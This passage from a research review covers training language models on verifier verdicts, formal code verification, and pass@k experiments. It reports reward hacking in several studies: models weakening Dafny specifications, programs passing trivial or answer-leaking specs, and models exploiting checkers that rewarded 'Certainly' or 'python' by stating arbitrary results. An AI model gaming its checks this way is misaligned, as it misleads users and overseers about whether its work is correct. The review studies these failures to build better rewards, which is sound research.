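| Tan, 7B model, filtered tasks | Code and proof | 0.3% * | 9.7% * |
| Tan, 30B model, filtered tasks, up to four attempts | Code and proof | 5.4% | 31.1% |
| *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, 35B model | Code and proof | 66.1% | 93.5% |

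*B stands for billion parameters. An asterisk marks an average reward, which includes partial credit, instead of a share of verified programs.*

In *Re:Form*, researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory trained models to add specifications to Dafny programs. The models first learned to imitate 3,000 examples annotated by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then trained on 4,500 more with reinforcement learning. When the reward depended only on correct syntax and Dafny's acceptance, the models learned to drop any clause that was hard to prove. Dafny then accepted more of their output, but the specifications got worse, because a specification that requires almost nothing of a program is easy to verify.

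The researchers then added a reward for specifications at least as strong as a reference. Dafny checks that the new precondition allows every input that the reference allows, and that the new postcondition implies the reference postcondition. If the reference for a sorting routine requires the output to be in order and a permutation of the input, a postcondition that requires only order doesn't earn the reward. The addition lowered the acceptance rate slightly and stopped the decline in quality.

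The researchers built the unfamiliar programs in the table by chaining together functions from LeetCode, a website of programming puzzles. The 8.3% is the score after imitation alone. Claude, which generated the training annotations, scored 2.7%. These scores are the shares that Dafny accepted, so they don't show how many specifications were strong.

Tan gave his models the specification and asked for the code and proof. The rise from 2.2% to 58.1% may overstate how much they learned, because he read some of the accepted programs and found that many tasks required very little. One specification required only that the result not be negative, so a program that always returned 0 passed. Another contained a function that computed the answer, and the model's program called it. Both programs passed even though Tan had already blocked changes to the contract and commands that switch off verification.

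Tan then used Claude Opus 4.5 to score the tasks for faithfulness, leaked answers and difficulty, and kept 1,149 of 2,334. On these, the 7B model's average reward peaked at 24.7% and fell back to 9.7%. The thesis's headline improvement, from 9.7% to 31.1%, compares this model with a larger one that could make four attempts and see Dafny's error messages. The larger model itself improved substantially, from 5.4% to 31.1%, but it hardly learned to use the error messages. In a sample of 320 logged test runs, 87 of the 90 successes came on the first attempt. All the test tasks came from the same collections as the training tasks, and Tan left transfer to other verifiers for future work.

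*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, from October 2026, describes a more informative reward. Instead of a bare pass or fail, it uses the share of proof obligations that a program meets, with postconditions counting most. Suppose a task has two postconditions, with weight 1, and four array-bounds checks, with weight 0.5. A program that fails one postcondition and passes everything else gets

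> (1 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 4/4) / (1 + 0.5) = 0.67

The number of obligations is fixed before the model starts, so the model can't improve its score by proving easier ones. Full verification adds 2 points. A program that verifies only because the model changed the specification scores between −1 and 0, and one that assumes what it should prove scores at most −2. An honest partial attempt scores between 0 and 1, so it always scores higher than cheating.

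With the same setup and an ordinary pass-or-fail reward, the model reached 71.0% instead of 93.5%. This fits the theory, since partial scores can rank the attempts in a group where every attempt fails and a pass-or-fail reward cannot. Training the model to imitate reference proofs left it at 53.2%, worse than with no training. The 93.5% is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the checkpoint that did best on the test tasks, and 4.8 points of it came from a second trained model that helped finish proofs. The trained model also improved from 17.2% to 36.6% on a set of simple functions in Verus, a Rust verifier it had never trained on.

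Sun, Yang and Pei (2026), in *Curriculum Proof Repair with Learned Counterexamples*, trained a 32B model to explain a failed proof by inventing a counterexample before repairing it. In one illustration, a search routine's invariant states that every number from position `high` onwards is greater than the target. The list [1, 3, 5], with target 5 and `high` = 2, is a counterexample because the number at position 2, counting from 0, is 5, which is not greater than the target. The invariant should therefore start one position later. Nobody checks these counterexamples directly. The model gets credit for them only when the repaired proof passes, with a further reward for stating invariants before others that depend on them. This addition improved results by 7.9 percentage points over a pass-or-fail reward. The model repaired 61.6% of 471 Verus problems at the first attempt, 5.7 points more than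 Claude Sonnet 4.5, a general model from 2025.

### Proofs have improved faster than specifications

Success rates on verified code depend heavily on what the model is given. According to *P³* (2026), the Vericoding benchmark provides the specification and requires the model to write the code and proof, while Verina and CLEVER were designed to have the model write all three.

Early results were low on tasks that required Lean proofs. Bursuc and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models could solve 82% of the Dafny tasks in their Vericoding benchmark, 44% of the Verus tasks and 27% of the Lean tasks. The Dafny figure counts a task as solved if any of several models solved it; Claude Opus 4.1 alone solved 67.5%. Tan notes that on Verina, OpenAI's o3 got 72.6% of the programs and 52.3% of the specifications right, but only 4.9% of the proofs. No model completed CLEVER's full task at a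 meaningful rate.

*Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) reports a system that had settled all 189 tasks in the proof part of Verina by October 2026, as well as 113 of the 143 CLEVER tasks that could run on its version of Lean. The statement to prove was fixed in advance, so the system did not have to write specifications. It used Anthropic's general-purpose model Fable 5 without further training and sometimes ran more than 300 copies of it on one proof, so the result is little evidence of the effect of training on Lean's verdicts.

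A task also counts as "settled" if the system disproves it. An earlier system from the company Harmonic settled 183 Verina tasks but proved only 160 of them. In the other 23, the supplied program did not meet its supplied specification, so the program, the specification or both were wrong in about 12% of this hand-curated benchmark.

A single attempt is still much less reliable. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports that on VeriContest, a set of Rust programming problems, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code from the description 92.18% of the time but produced an acceptable proof for given code only 13.95% of the time. Larger programs are hard even with many attempts. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to write and verify 43 software projects in Lean. The best agent met 87.3% of the individual specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 projects.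 The missing proofs mostly depended on facts shared across a project, which the agent had not discovered.

In five cases in that study, an agent replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler, less efficient one that met the same specifications. It could then prove all 250 specifications, compared with 201 for the original algorithms. The replacements were legitimate because the specifications did not limit running time, but a user who wanted the faster program would not have got it.

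Nobody has an equally strong checker for the specifications themselves. VeriContest tests a proposed specification on correct examples and on altered ones that it should reject. CLEVER requires the proposed specification to match a reference specification, which somebody has to write. Ye and colleagues let agents submit proofs that a specification was impossible to meet, and found errors that human reviewers had missed. That method doesn't detect specifications that are too weak, because they are easy to meet.

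### The lean-zip library

The most closely examined piece of AI-written verified code is lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib. Ten AI agents wrote it in Lean without human help and proved it correct. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte, at any compression level, and then decompressing it returns the original.

The theorem covers every such input, but it doesn't require the compressed data to be smaller. A compressor and decompressor that both copied their input unchanged would also satisfy it. Other evidence has to rule that out, and Lean's developers say the library also passed zlib's test suite.

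The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a programmer's attempt to break the program in April 2026. He gave the code to a Claude agent after removing the theorems and documentation, so that Claude would not learn of the proofs and give up early. He also removed the links to the original C library. Claude then ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours. Fuzzers are programs that feed altered and malformed data to software until something breaks. Claude also wrote 48 files by hand, modelled on known attacks on zlib.

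After 105,823,818 runs, Claude had found no memory errors in the verified code. It found two faults elsewhere:

- The part that reads ZIP archives had no proofs. It believed whatever size a file's header claimed, so a file of 156 bytes could claim to contain several exabytes and make the program run out of memory and crash.
- The Lean runtime, a layer of C++ code that every Lean program uses, had a buffer overflow. To store n bytes it reserved n + 24, but a 64-bit number wraps round to zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1. A request for 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes therefore reserved only 23, and the program could write far past the end of that space. The flaw affected every version of Lean 4 released up to then.

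The post fairly compares this with Csmith's results on CompCert, but the round-trip theorem doesn't fully explain the clean result. Lean's language rules prevent most memory errors in ordinary Lean code even without the theorem, and memory errors were the main thing this kind of fuzzing could detect.

### Whether a proof can replace trust in the author

Supporters of formal verification argue that a proof makes it irrelevant who or what wrote the code. A language model can write code faster than anyone can review it, and that code may be careless or even deceptive. If the code comes with a proof, the reader needs to trust only the theorem's statement and the software that checks the proof and runs the code. The same few tools can serve millions of programs, which justifies scrutinizing them closely. Lean's developers also encourage people to write independent proof-checking kernels, so that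 a mistake in one shows up as a disagreement with the others.

Testing gives no comparable guarantee. *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, by Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, gives the probability that a bug affecting a share ε of inputs survives k random tests as (1 − ε)ᵏ. A thousand tests miss a one-in-10,000 bug about 90% of the time, and an attacker can search for the inputs that trigger it. A bug in Java's standard binary search lasted nearly a decade because adding two positions overflowed only on lists much longer than the ones people tested.

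Their own experiment doesn't show how often this happens with AI-written code. They had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 write programs for two Lean benchmarks, then asked each model to prove its test-passing programs right or wrong. Neither model proved any of these programs wrong, but most weren't proved right either. Those programs may have been correct, or the models may have been too weak to expose the errors.

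Sceptics, including people who write formal proofs for a living, reply that formal code can be written as carelessly as any other code. An AI system can define a concept wrongly and make the theorem trivial, or verify a simpler program in place of a complicated one. The proof is valid in both cases, which can discourage people from looking further. A user can demand a theorem that covers more, such as running time, the compiler or the hardware, but somebody then has to review a longer specification, and at some point that takes as much work as checking the code did.

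How soon that happens depends on the program. The lean-zip theorem is a few lines long, and a programmer can understand it in minutes without reading the compression algorithm. Specifications of everyday software are longer. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, the median specification was 16 lines for textbook-style Dafny programs and 117 lines for changes to real Python projects. A person can still review 117 lines, but people and models got much shorter specifications wrong in Verina and in Tan's training tasks.

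## Experiments: does training on verdicts add solutions the base model could not reach?

Many of the provers and verified-code models in the last two sections improved after training, but few experiments gave the untrained model hundreds of attempts at the same problems. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether training added new solutions or only made the model produce solutions it could already find more often. Since 2025 several groups have made this comparison, mostly in programming and in contest mathematics, where the checker matches final answers.

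### Curves that cross

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave base models and their RLVR-trained versions up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. The models were Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and several Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion. The mathematics problems came from six benchmarks. The easiest consisted of primary-school exercises, and one of the hardest was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

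The trained models did better than the base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set that includes many physics questions, the 32B base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. The pattern was similar for programming problems and for mathematics questions with images.

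Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it along the way. The figures are percentages of problems solved:

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

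Most of the gain in one-attempt accuracy on new problems came in the first 150 training steps, while accuracy with 256 attempts fell by less than a point. The next 300 steps raised one-attempt accuracy by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the new ones, and most of the drop in accuracy with 256 attempts happened during these steps.

Training can raise a model's average success rate with one attempt per problem while lowering it with many attempts. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of its attempts and problem B in 1%, and training raises A to 90% but lowers B to 0.01%. The average with one attempt rises from 5.5% to 45%. With 256 attempts, the base model is almost certain to solve A and has a 92% chance of solving B, for an average of 96%. The trained model is also almost certain to solve A but has only a 2.5% chance of solving B, so its average is 51%.

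Yue and colleagues conclude that training makes some of the base model's existing solutions more likely at the expense of others, an effect called sharpening. The crossing curves show that the trained model lost some solutions, but it could also have gained a smaller number of new ones. Checking for such gains requires comparing the models problem by problem.

On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the 7B base model solved 23 at least once and its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a published sample of about 50 programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model 20, including one the base model missed. These results are consistent with sharpening, but the samples are small, and the four-problem difference on AIME could be chance.

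Yue and colleagues also measured how probable the trained model's responses were under the base model, and found them about as probable as the responses the base model tends to write itself. They used only two AIME problems, and the measure is an average over tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model writes one at a time. A long text can have a high average and still be extremely unlikely as a whole.

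The researchers also tested a 7B model that had learned by imitating solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. It stayed clearly ahead of its base model at every number of attempts, so imitating a teacher had extended the model's reach where training on verdicts had not. The researchers leave open whether much longer training on verdicts could do the same. Training on verdicts also did not make the model reliably find in one attempt the solutions its base model could find in many. With each of six algorithms, the trained model's one-attempt accuracy remained more than 40 points below the base model's accuracy with 256 attempts.

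### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Lucky guesses inflate pass@k when the checker only matches answers, so the base models' strong results at large k might be partly guesses.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares the base model Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained on 17,000 mathematics problems. When only answers counted, the base model caught up, as Yue and colleagues had found. When the reasoning also had to be right, the trained model stayed well ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, which appeared after the base model's training data ended, so the base model could not have memorised those problems. An 8B language model judged each solution several times, and the researchers read some of the disputed cases themselves.

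On two easier benchmarks the gap was small, because the base model could solve most of the problems given enough attempts. There was no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suggest this was because the training problems all had whole-number answers, while many of Minerva's problems do not.

Yue and colleagues checked whether guessing could explain their results. They removed the 12 AIME 2024 problems that their 7B base model could sometimes get right without any working, and the curves for the other 18 showed a similar pattern. They also read the solutions to the problems that each model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had at least one correct argument for five of six such problems, leaving out an ambiguous case, and the trained model had one for four of six. So guessing can't explain all their results, although six problems is a very small sample. A different weakness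 of Wen and colleagues' method is that an automatic judge may prefer solutions that spell out their steps. If training made the solutions more explicit without making them more correct, part of the gap would come from this preference.

Programming avoids most of this problem because a guessed program rarely passes a set of tests. Wen and colleagues compared a 7B model before and after RLVR on six versions of LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems. The trained model stayed ahead on most versions at up to 1,024 attempts. A second trained model had a similar lead on the newest version, and with many attempts that lead came only from the medium and hard problems. Yue and colleagues found the opposite for programming with other models, so the result seems to depend on how developers carry out the training. Both successful models started from a model that had already been trained to imitate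 DeepSeek-R1. The comparison was with that starting model, so the lead with many attempts came from the later training.

Wen and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that rewarding correct answers will favour correct reasoning on average, if correct reasoning leads to the right answer more often than incorrect reasoning does. This argument resembles the earlier result about checkers that err at random.

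However, this improvement isn't guaranteed. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a 3B model on 40 kinds of puzzle. They cut the model's reasoning short at different points to see whether its answer changed, and checked whether another model would infer the same answer from the reasoning alone as from the reasoning and the question together. After training, the reasoning had less influence on the answer in 19 tasks, and in 17 the other model was less often able to infer the same answer from the reasoning alone. On tasks where both measures ended up low, a model trained to answer immediately improved about as much as one trained to reason first.

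These puzzles differ from AIME problems, which a small model can rarely solve without intermediate steps, so the finding doesn't contradict Wen and colleagues' measurements. But it does mean a rising score from an answer matcher is poor evidence of better reasoning. Yu and colleagues found that both measures improved reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. A short phase of imitating good solutions before the reinforcement learning also helped, as did an extra reward when the answer depended on the reasoning.

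### Borrowing a few of the trained model's choices

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied which of the trained model's choices produce its better results. They used the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025 and a 4B Qwen3 base model, whose one-attempt accuracy had risen from 10.0% to 19.3% after RLVR. Their method runs both models together:

1. Give both models the text written so far and find each one's most probable next token.
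2. If the two tokens are the same, let the base model write the next token in its usual way, by sampling.
3. If they differ, use the trained model's token.
4. Repeat until the solution is finished.

Replacing the base model's token with the trained model's at only about 4% of positions raised accuracy to 18.4%, achieving 90.5% of the gain from training.

The trained model nearly always began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to begin with the same word recovered 35% of the gain. Most of the rest came from later tokens. In the successful solutions to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, three quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording. The trained model also wrote "Wait" far more often than the base model, usually before checking a step. Forcing "Wait" by a fixed rule lowered accuracy to 4.5%, so the benefit depended on using it in the right places.

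These solutions averaged about 6,200 tokens, so four per cent of the tokens amounts to roughly 250 choices. If the base model would have made each of those choices 30% of the time, its chance of making all 250 would be about 1 in 10¹³¹. The solution may still have been within reach, because many different texts can express the same argument. But with odds this small, "the base model could already have written it" is too loose a test, and the better measure is the base model's chance of writing any correct solution.

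Zhang and colleagues estimated that chance with a separate, larger set of attempts:

| Method | Solved with 1 attempt | Solved with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 61.6% |
| Trained model | 19.8% | 61.4% |
| Base model with borrowed tokens | 19.0% | 67.5% |
| Random mix of whole solutions from both models | 19.0% | 61.5% |

The first two rows show the pattern Yue and colleagues found, but in a newer model. The trained model led by 8 to 10 points up to 64 attempts, and its lead had disappeared by 256. Comparing by number of attempts favours the trained model, because its solutions were twice as long as the base model's. The base model could have made about 500 attempts with the tokens the trained model used for 256.

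The third row beats the trained model by 6.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.8 to 11.0. It beats the base model by 5.9 points, but that interval runs from −0.3 to 10.7, so the gain may not be real. Zhang and colleagues therefore don't claim that training created new solutions. Their result does suggest that a model can keep most of the accuracy gain from RLVR without the full loss of variety that usually comes with it.

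They also tried sharpening the base model without training. Their method aims to sample each response in proportion to the fourth power of its probability, so a response twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. On MATH-500, an easier benchmark, this recovered 18% to 27% of the gain from training for three models. On AIME it brought no consistent gain. If RLVR only exaggerated the base model's preferences, this procedure should have done better. However, the sampling method is approximate and left 22% of long solutions without a final answer, so its poor results are only moderate evidence against the sharpening account.

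### Longer training and new skills

One objection to Yue and colleagues is that the training they studied was too short and too narrow. In 2025 Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA tried much longer training in a project called ProRL (Prolonged Reinforcement Learning). NVIDIA reported that the additional steps could extend the range of problems a model solves. The gains appeared on tasks where the base model did poorly, particularly two-dimensional puzzles made of letters. Wen and colleagues note that Liu's team reported new patterns of reasoning but also acknowledged losses in pass@k. Longer training seems to have extended what the model could solve on some unfamiliar tasks, but not on every task.

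New abilities are hard to trace to their source when a model trains on a large mixture of problems, so several groups have used artificial tasks in which they control what the model knows beforehand. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) first taught a model individual functions that change strings of letters. They then used reinforcement learning on problems that required applying two functions in a row. For example, if one function reverses a string and another doubles its last letter, the model has to work out that "cat" becomes "tac" and then "tacc".

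The model learned to combine pairs of functions it had never seen together, and could then handle longer chains than any in its training. The skill also carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's individual operations. Training the model to imitate examples from the same data produced none of these results. Yuan and colleagues explain in a blog post about the work that reinforcement learning on single functions didn't teach the model to combine them either. They also argue that base models catch up at large k only on tasks where they were already fairly good.

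Other experiments mostly suggest that models learn to combine skills only when the training problems require it. In *OMEGA* (2025), a study of mathematics problems, models trained on two skills separately often scored above 69% on each but usually failed when a problem needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found a similar asymmetry, in which training on combined tasks also improved the individual skills. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of ordinary mathematics problems so that the answer to one became an input to the other. A 4B model trained on these pairs reached 69.4% accuracy on chains of three, compared with 40.3% when trained on the original problems. Accuracy here is averaged over attempts, so it doesn't show whether the model could already solve the chains occasionally.

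*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a result that conflicts with Yuan and colleagues'. Its models could already solve individual algebra problems and were then trained on chains of three to five of them. Reinforcement learning extended the skill to these longer chains if the models had first imitated some worked chains of two, but brought no improvement if they had seen no chains. Chain length may explain the disagreement. Yuan and colleagues trained on chains of two, which a model might sometimes solve unaided. With three to five problems, nearly every attempt may fail at first, and a group of attempts that all fail provides no training signal.

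The order in which models learn also depends on how the parts fit together. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. For example, 3, 5, 2 and 1 can make 8 as (3 + 5) × (2 − 1). Models trained by reinforcement learning alone solved puzzles with more numbers than they had practised on, using some arrangements new to them. They mastered expressions that split into two equal halves, like the one above, before deeply nested ones. They continued to struggle when most of the nesting was on the right, as in 3 × (5 − (2 + 1)).

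### From no successes to nearly all

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest case of training adding solutions the base model could not reach. It adapts Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which the player builds a factory and robots carrying strips of coloured tape pass through it. The factory has two kinds of part. One removes a colour from the front of the tape and sends the robot in a direction that depends on that colour, and the other adds a colour to the end. Sun and colleagues invented a programming language for these factories and wrote new puzzles, so a model could not have already seen the solutions. In the family of puzzles they studied most, the factory must accept tapes that contain a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

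A 4B Qwen3 model solved none of these puzzles with 128 attempts each. Ordinary training with a pass-or-fail reward got nowhere, as theory predicts when every attempt fails. The researchers then used the checker's test cases to give partial credit:

1. They first rewarded each program for the share of tests that it passed. The model improved for about 100 steps and then stalled, with almost no complete solutions.
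2. From there, they switched to a reward for passing every test. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded.
3. The success rate then rose abruptly, and the model finished with complete solutions to all 100 held-out puzzles.

The model received no worked solutions from a teacher. All of its improvement came from running its own programs on tests, although the checker had to return more than a single verdict. Researchers still guided the training considerably by writing the tests and choosing when to change the reward.

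The method failed on a harder family of factory puzzles, where partial credit rose a little and then stopped, and the model never produced a complete solution. Training on easier puzzles could replace the partial credit, but only with some kinds of puzzle. Puzzles about matching other colour patterns prepared the model for the target family, while equally difficult puzzles that treated colours as binary digits did not.

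Sun and colleagues also trained the model to write simulations of bouncing balls. The training problems covered six features separately, such as gravity or a moving container. The trained model then wrote correct programs for 60% to 70% of problems that combined two features, though it had previously solved almost none of them. It still solved almost no problems that needed a different idea, such as recognising that a special starting position makes the motion repeat exactly. *OMEGA* found the same in mathematics. Both studies support the view that training on verdicts extends and recombines methods more readily than it invents them. However, both used models that were small even in 2025, and much larger systems have since solved problems that needed new ideas.

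### When a teacher supplies the first solutions

When every attempt at a problem fails, a developer can also show the model a solution. Cai, Fang and colleagues built a training procedure around this idea. They gave the model 256 attempts at each training problem and sorted the problems by how soon a correct answer appeared. A stronger teacher model then wrote solutions to between 20 and 43 problems that the model could barely solve or not solve at all. The researchers trained the model to imitate those solutions, continued with ordinary reinforcement learning on problems in a suitable range of difficulty, and repeated the cycle twice more.

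Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, the new procedure raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by an average of 0.5 points. But ordinary RLVR can raise or lower the number of problems a model solves in 256 attempts, depending on the model and the problems. With it, one model's pass@256 on AIME 2025 rose from 12.2% to 36.7%, slightly more than with the new procedure, while another model's score on MATH-500 fell from 73.6% to 55.4%.

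The teacher wrote the missing solutions, so the 9.8-point improvement doesn't show that a system exceeded what its checker and base model could provide. There were few examples, but each could teach a method that applies to many problems. The comparison also lacks a version that imitated the teacher without reinforcement learning afterwards, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from each. Yue and colleagues had already found that imitating a stronger model can, by itself, let a model solve problems it couldn't solve before.

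The scores also count a correct final answer even if the reasoning is wrong. A program guessing at random would solve about 23% of AIME problems within 256 attempts, and several of the untrained models scored lower than that. Part of those models' improvement may come from giving a usable answer more often. MATH-500 provides better evidence because its answers are harder to guess, and the procedure improved all five models on it.

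### The comparison in Lean

Lean would give a cleaner test than answer matching, since a guess cannot pass its kernel and nobody has to judge the reasoning separately. Andre He, Daniel Fried and Sean Welleck studied sharpening in formal theorem proving in 2025. According to Cai, Fang and colleagues' summary of the result, GRPO can turn into mere sharpening when rare correct attempts don't get enough weight. This agrees with the earlier theoretical result that the most common kind of accepted attempt tends to dominate. It also suggests that lucky guesses aren't the only reason base models catch up. To counter the problem, He, Fried and Welleck gave unlikely successes a larger reward.

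The larger Lean systems provide only indirect evidence. Seed-Prover 1.5 trained only on statements its starting model could already prove occasionally. Li and colleagues trained Goedel-Prover-V2 further on solved problems, but this made too little difference to show a crossing in either direction. Sun and colleagues' benchmark includes four families of Lean problems, but their main experiments used the factories and simulations. A similar experiment in Lean, starting from theorems the base model fails to prove in thousands of attempts, would be much stronger evidence than another comparison on AIME.

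### What a limited number of attempts can prove

If a model fails 256 times in a row, its success rate per attempt is probably below 1.2%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. The rate could be zero, but it could also be 0.3%, in which case all 256 attempts would fail 46% of the time. At that rate, a second set of 256 attempts by the same untrained model would include at least one success 54% of the time. Some problems that seem to become solvable after training are therefore ones the base model could already solve but happened to miss in its first set of attempts.

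Cai, Fang and colleagues' results show how to allow for luck. If each pairing of a model with a problem counts as one case, the base models failed in 538 cases, and the trained models solved 226 of those. The trained models failed in the other 312 and in 350 overall, so they must have failed in 38 cases that the base models had solved. If training had changed nothing, luck would have produced about as many changes in each direction. The difference between 226 and 38 is too large for luck alone, though luck probably explains some of the 226.

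The same caution applies to losses. A trained model that fails a problem its base model solved once in 256 attempts may still be able to solve it with more attempts. Pass@256 measures whether a solution is likely within 256 attempts, and as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, no finite set of attempts can show everything a model is able to write.

These experiments can't prove that a base model could never have found a solution, because a language model gives every possible text some probability, but they can show roughly how many attempts it would have needed. In Sun and colleagues' factory puzzles, the base model failed all 128 attempts on each of 100 puzzles. Those 12,800 failures put its average success rate below about 0.023%, so it would need more than 4,000 attempts per solution on average, while the trained model usually needs one. Training used information about which tests each program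 failed, and the base model might also have done better if it could have seen those results and revised its programs.

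## Experiments: training against a flawed checker

The comparisons in the last section mostly took the checker's verdicts as given. To test whether a model can be more accurate than a flawed checker, researchers train the model with rewards from that checker, then score the results with a better checker that is not used in training.

### Random errors mostly average out

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a set of short Python problems with three tests each. They randomly flipped some of the verdicts between pass and fail. In the main experiment, they chose at random whether to flip the verdicts for a whole group of attempts at a problem, and chose again each time the problem came up. They then used the unaltered tests to score the model on 90 held-out problems.

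The score, roughly the share of tests passed, was 89.0% with clean verdicts. It stayed within 1 point of that when verdicts were flipped for up to 20% of groups, though at 20% the 95% interval for the difference runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The score was 2 points lower than with clean verdicts at 30%, and it dropped substantially at 40% and above. Plesner and colleagues don't claim a general threshold.

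In GRPO, flipping a whole group reverses every advantage A in it. If this happens to a share p of groups, then

> average advantage = (1 − p) × A + p × (−A) = (1 − 2p) × A

At p = 0.2, four updates in five push the right way and one pushes the wrong way, which leaves 60% of the signal, and at p = 0.5 no signal is left. Flipping individual attempts did more harm than flipping whole groups, probably because it changes which attempts in a group look best. At a rate of 10%, flipping individual attempts lowered the best score by 3.6 points, compared with 0.9 for whole groups, though the 3.6-point figure comes from only two runs.

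When the researchers flipped the verdicts in 40% of groups, only 60% of the verdicts were right, yet the model solved 75.6% of the held-out problems at the first attempt. It exceeded its checker by that measure, but part of the improvement came from a penalty for badly formatted answers, which the researchers never flipped.

An experiment with arithmetic avoids this complication. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which an exact checker is easy to write. In one run they made the checker reject half of all correct answers at random. A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters still reached 84.1% accuracy, compared with 85.6% under the exact checker. The model was much more accurate than the flawed checker, which would judge only about 58% of the model's answers correctly (half of the 84.1% that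 were right and all of the 15.9% that were wrong).

Some models average out errors less well. In the same experiment, a 7B OLMo 3 model reached 80.0%, which is above the flawed checker's accuracy but well below the 93.5% it reached with the exact checker. Gupta and Joshi also cite an experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped, although Rad and colleagues' theory predicts only slower learning in that case.

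### Wrong entries in the answer key

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced the right answer in the key with the model's own most frequent wrong answer for a share of the training problems. The checker therefore made the same errors every time one of those problems came up.

When up to 30% of the answer key was replaced, results on held-out problems stayed close to those with a clean key in most settings. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science even with 70% replaced. Llama models got worse in both subjects once 50% was replaced, as did Qwen models on graph puzzles.

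Only the correct entries in the answer key share methods that a model can learn, and this doesn't help a model that memorises. In mathematics, Llama's training reward rose almost equally fast whatever share of the key was wrong. Rahman and colleagues saw a similar difference between models when they trained on eight problems with correct answers. A 3B Llama model neared its maximum reward after 55 steps, by which point it had gained 10.8 points on MATH-500, while a 1.5B Qwen model specialised in mathematics took 302 steps and gained 29.7. According to a language model used as a judge, Llama's correct answers also came more often with reasoning that didn't support them.

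They then gave the Llama base model further training on mathematical text and had it imitate worked reasoning. After this preparation, it improved even when 70% of the answer key was wrong. Imitating solutions without the reasoning brought at most modest gains.

Qwen's tolerance may partly reflect earlier exposure to the test problems. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model could complete the text of more than half of them, so it had probably been trained on the benchmark before. Gupta and Joshi also report that Yuxuan Zhu and Daniel Kang found that scores fell steadily as more of the answer key was replaced with a model's own wrong answers, from a loss of 1.5 points with 10% of the key wrong to 9.8 points with all of it wrong.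 In Zhu and Kang's data, 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers were right, which can make a corrupted key look less harmful than it is.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Egashira and colleagues also gave their exact checker consistent faults. The figures are percentages of right answers on new problems after training:

| Fault in the checker | Qwen3, 1.7B | OLMo 3, 7B |
|---|---|---|
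| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers, at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Consistently rejecting a format did little harm because the models learned to avoid it. Even when the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic.

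Consistently accepting certain wrong answers was much worse. When near misses passed, the checker was accepting nearly everything by about step 50, so the attempts in a group no longer differed in reward and learning stalled. Rewarding the word "Certainly" had a similar effect, since it is only an opening word and can go with correct working. The word "python" came with a habit of writing code that the model couldn't run and then stating an arbitrary result, and rewarding the word spread that habit.

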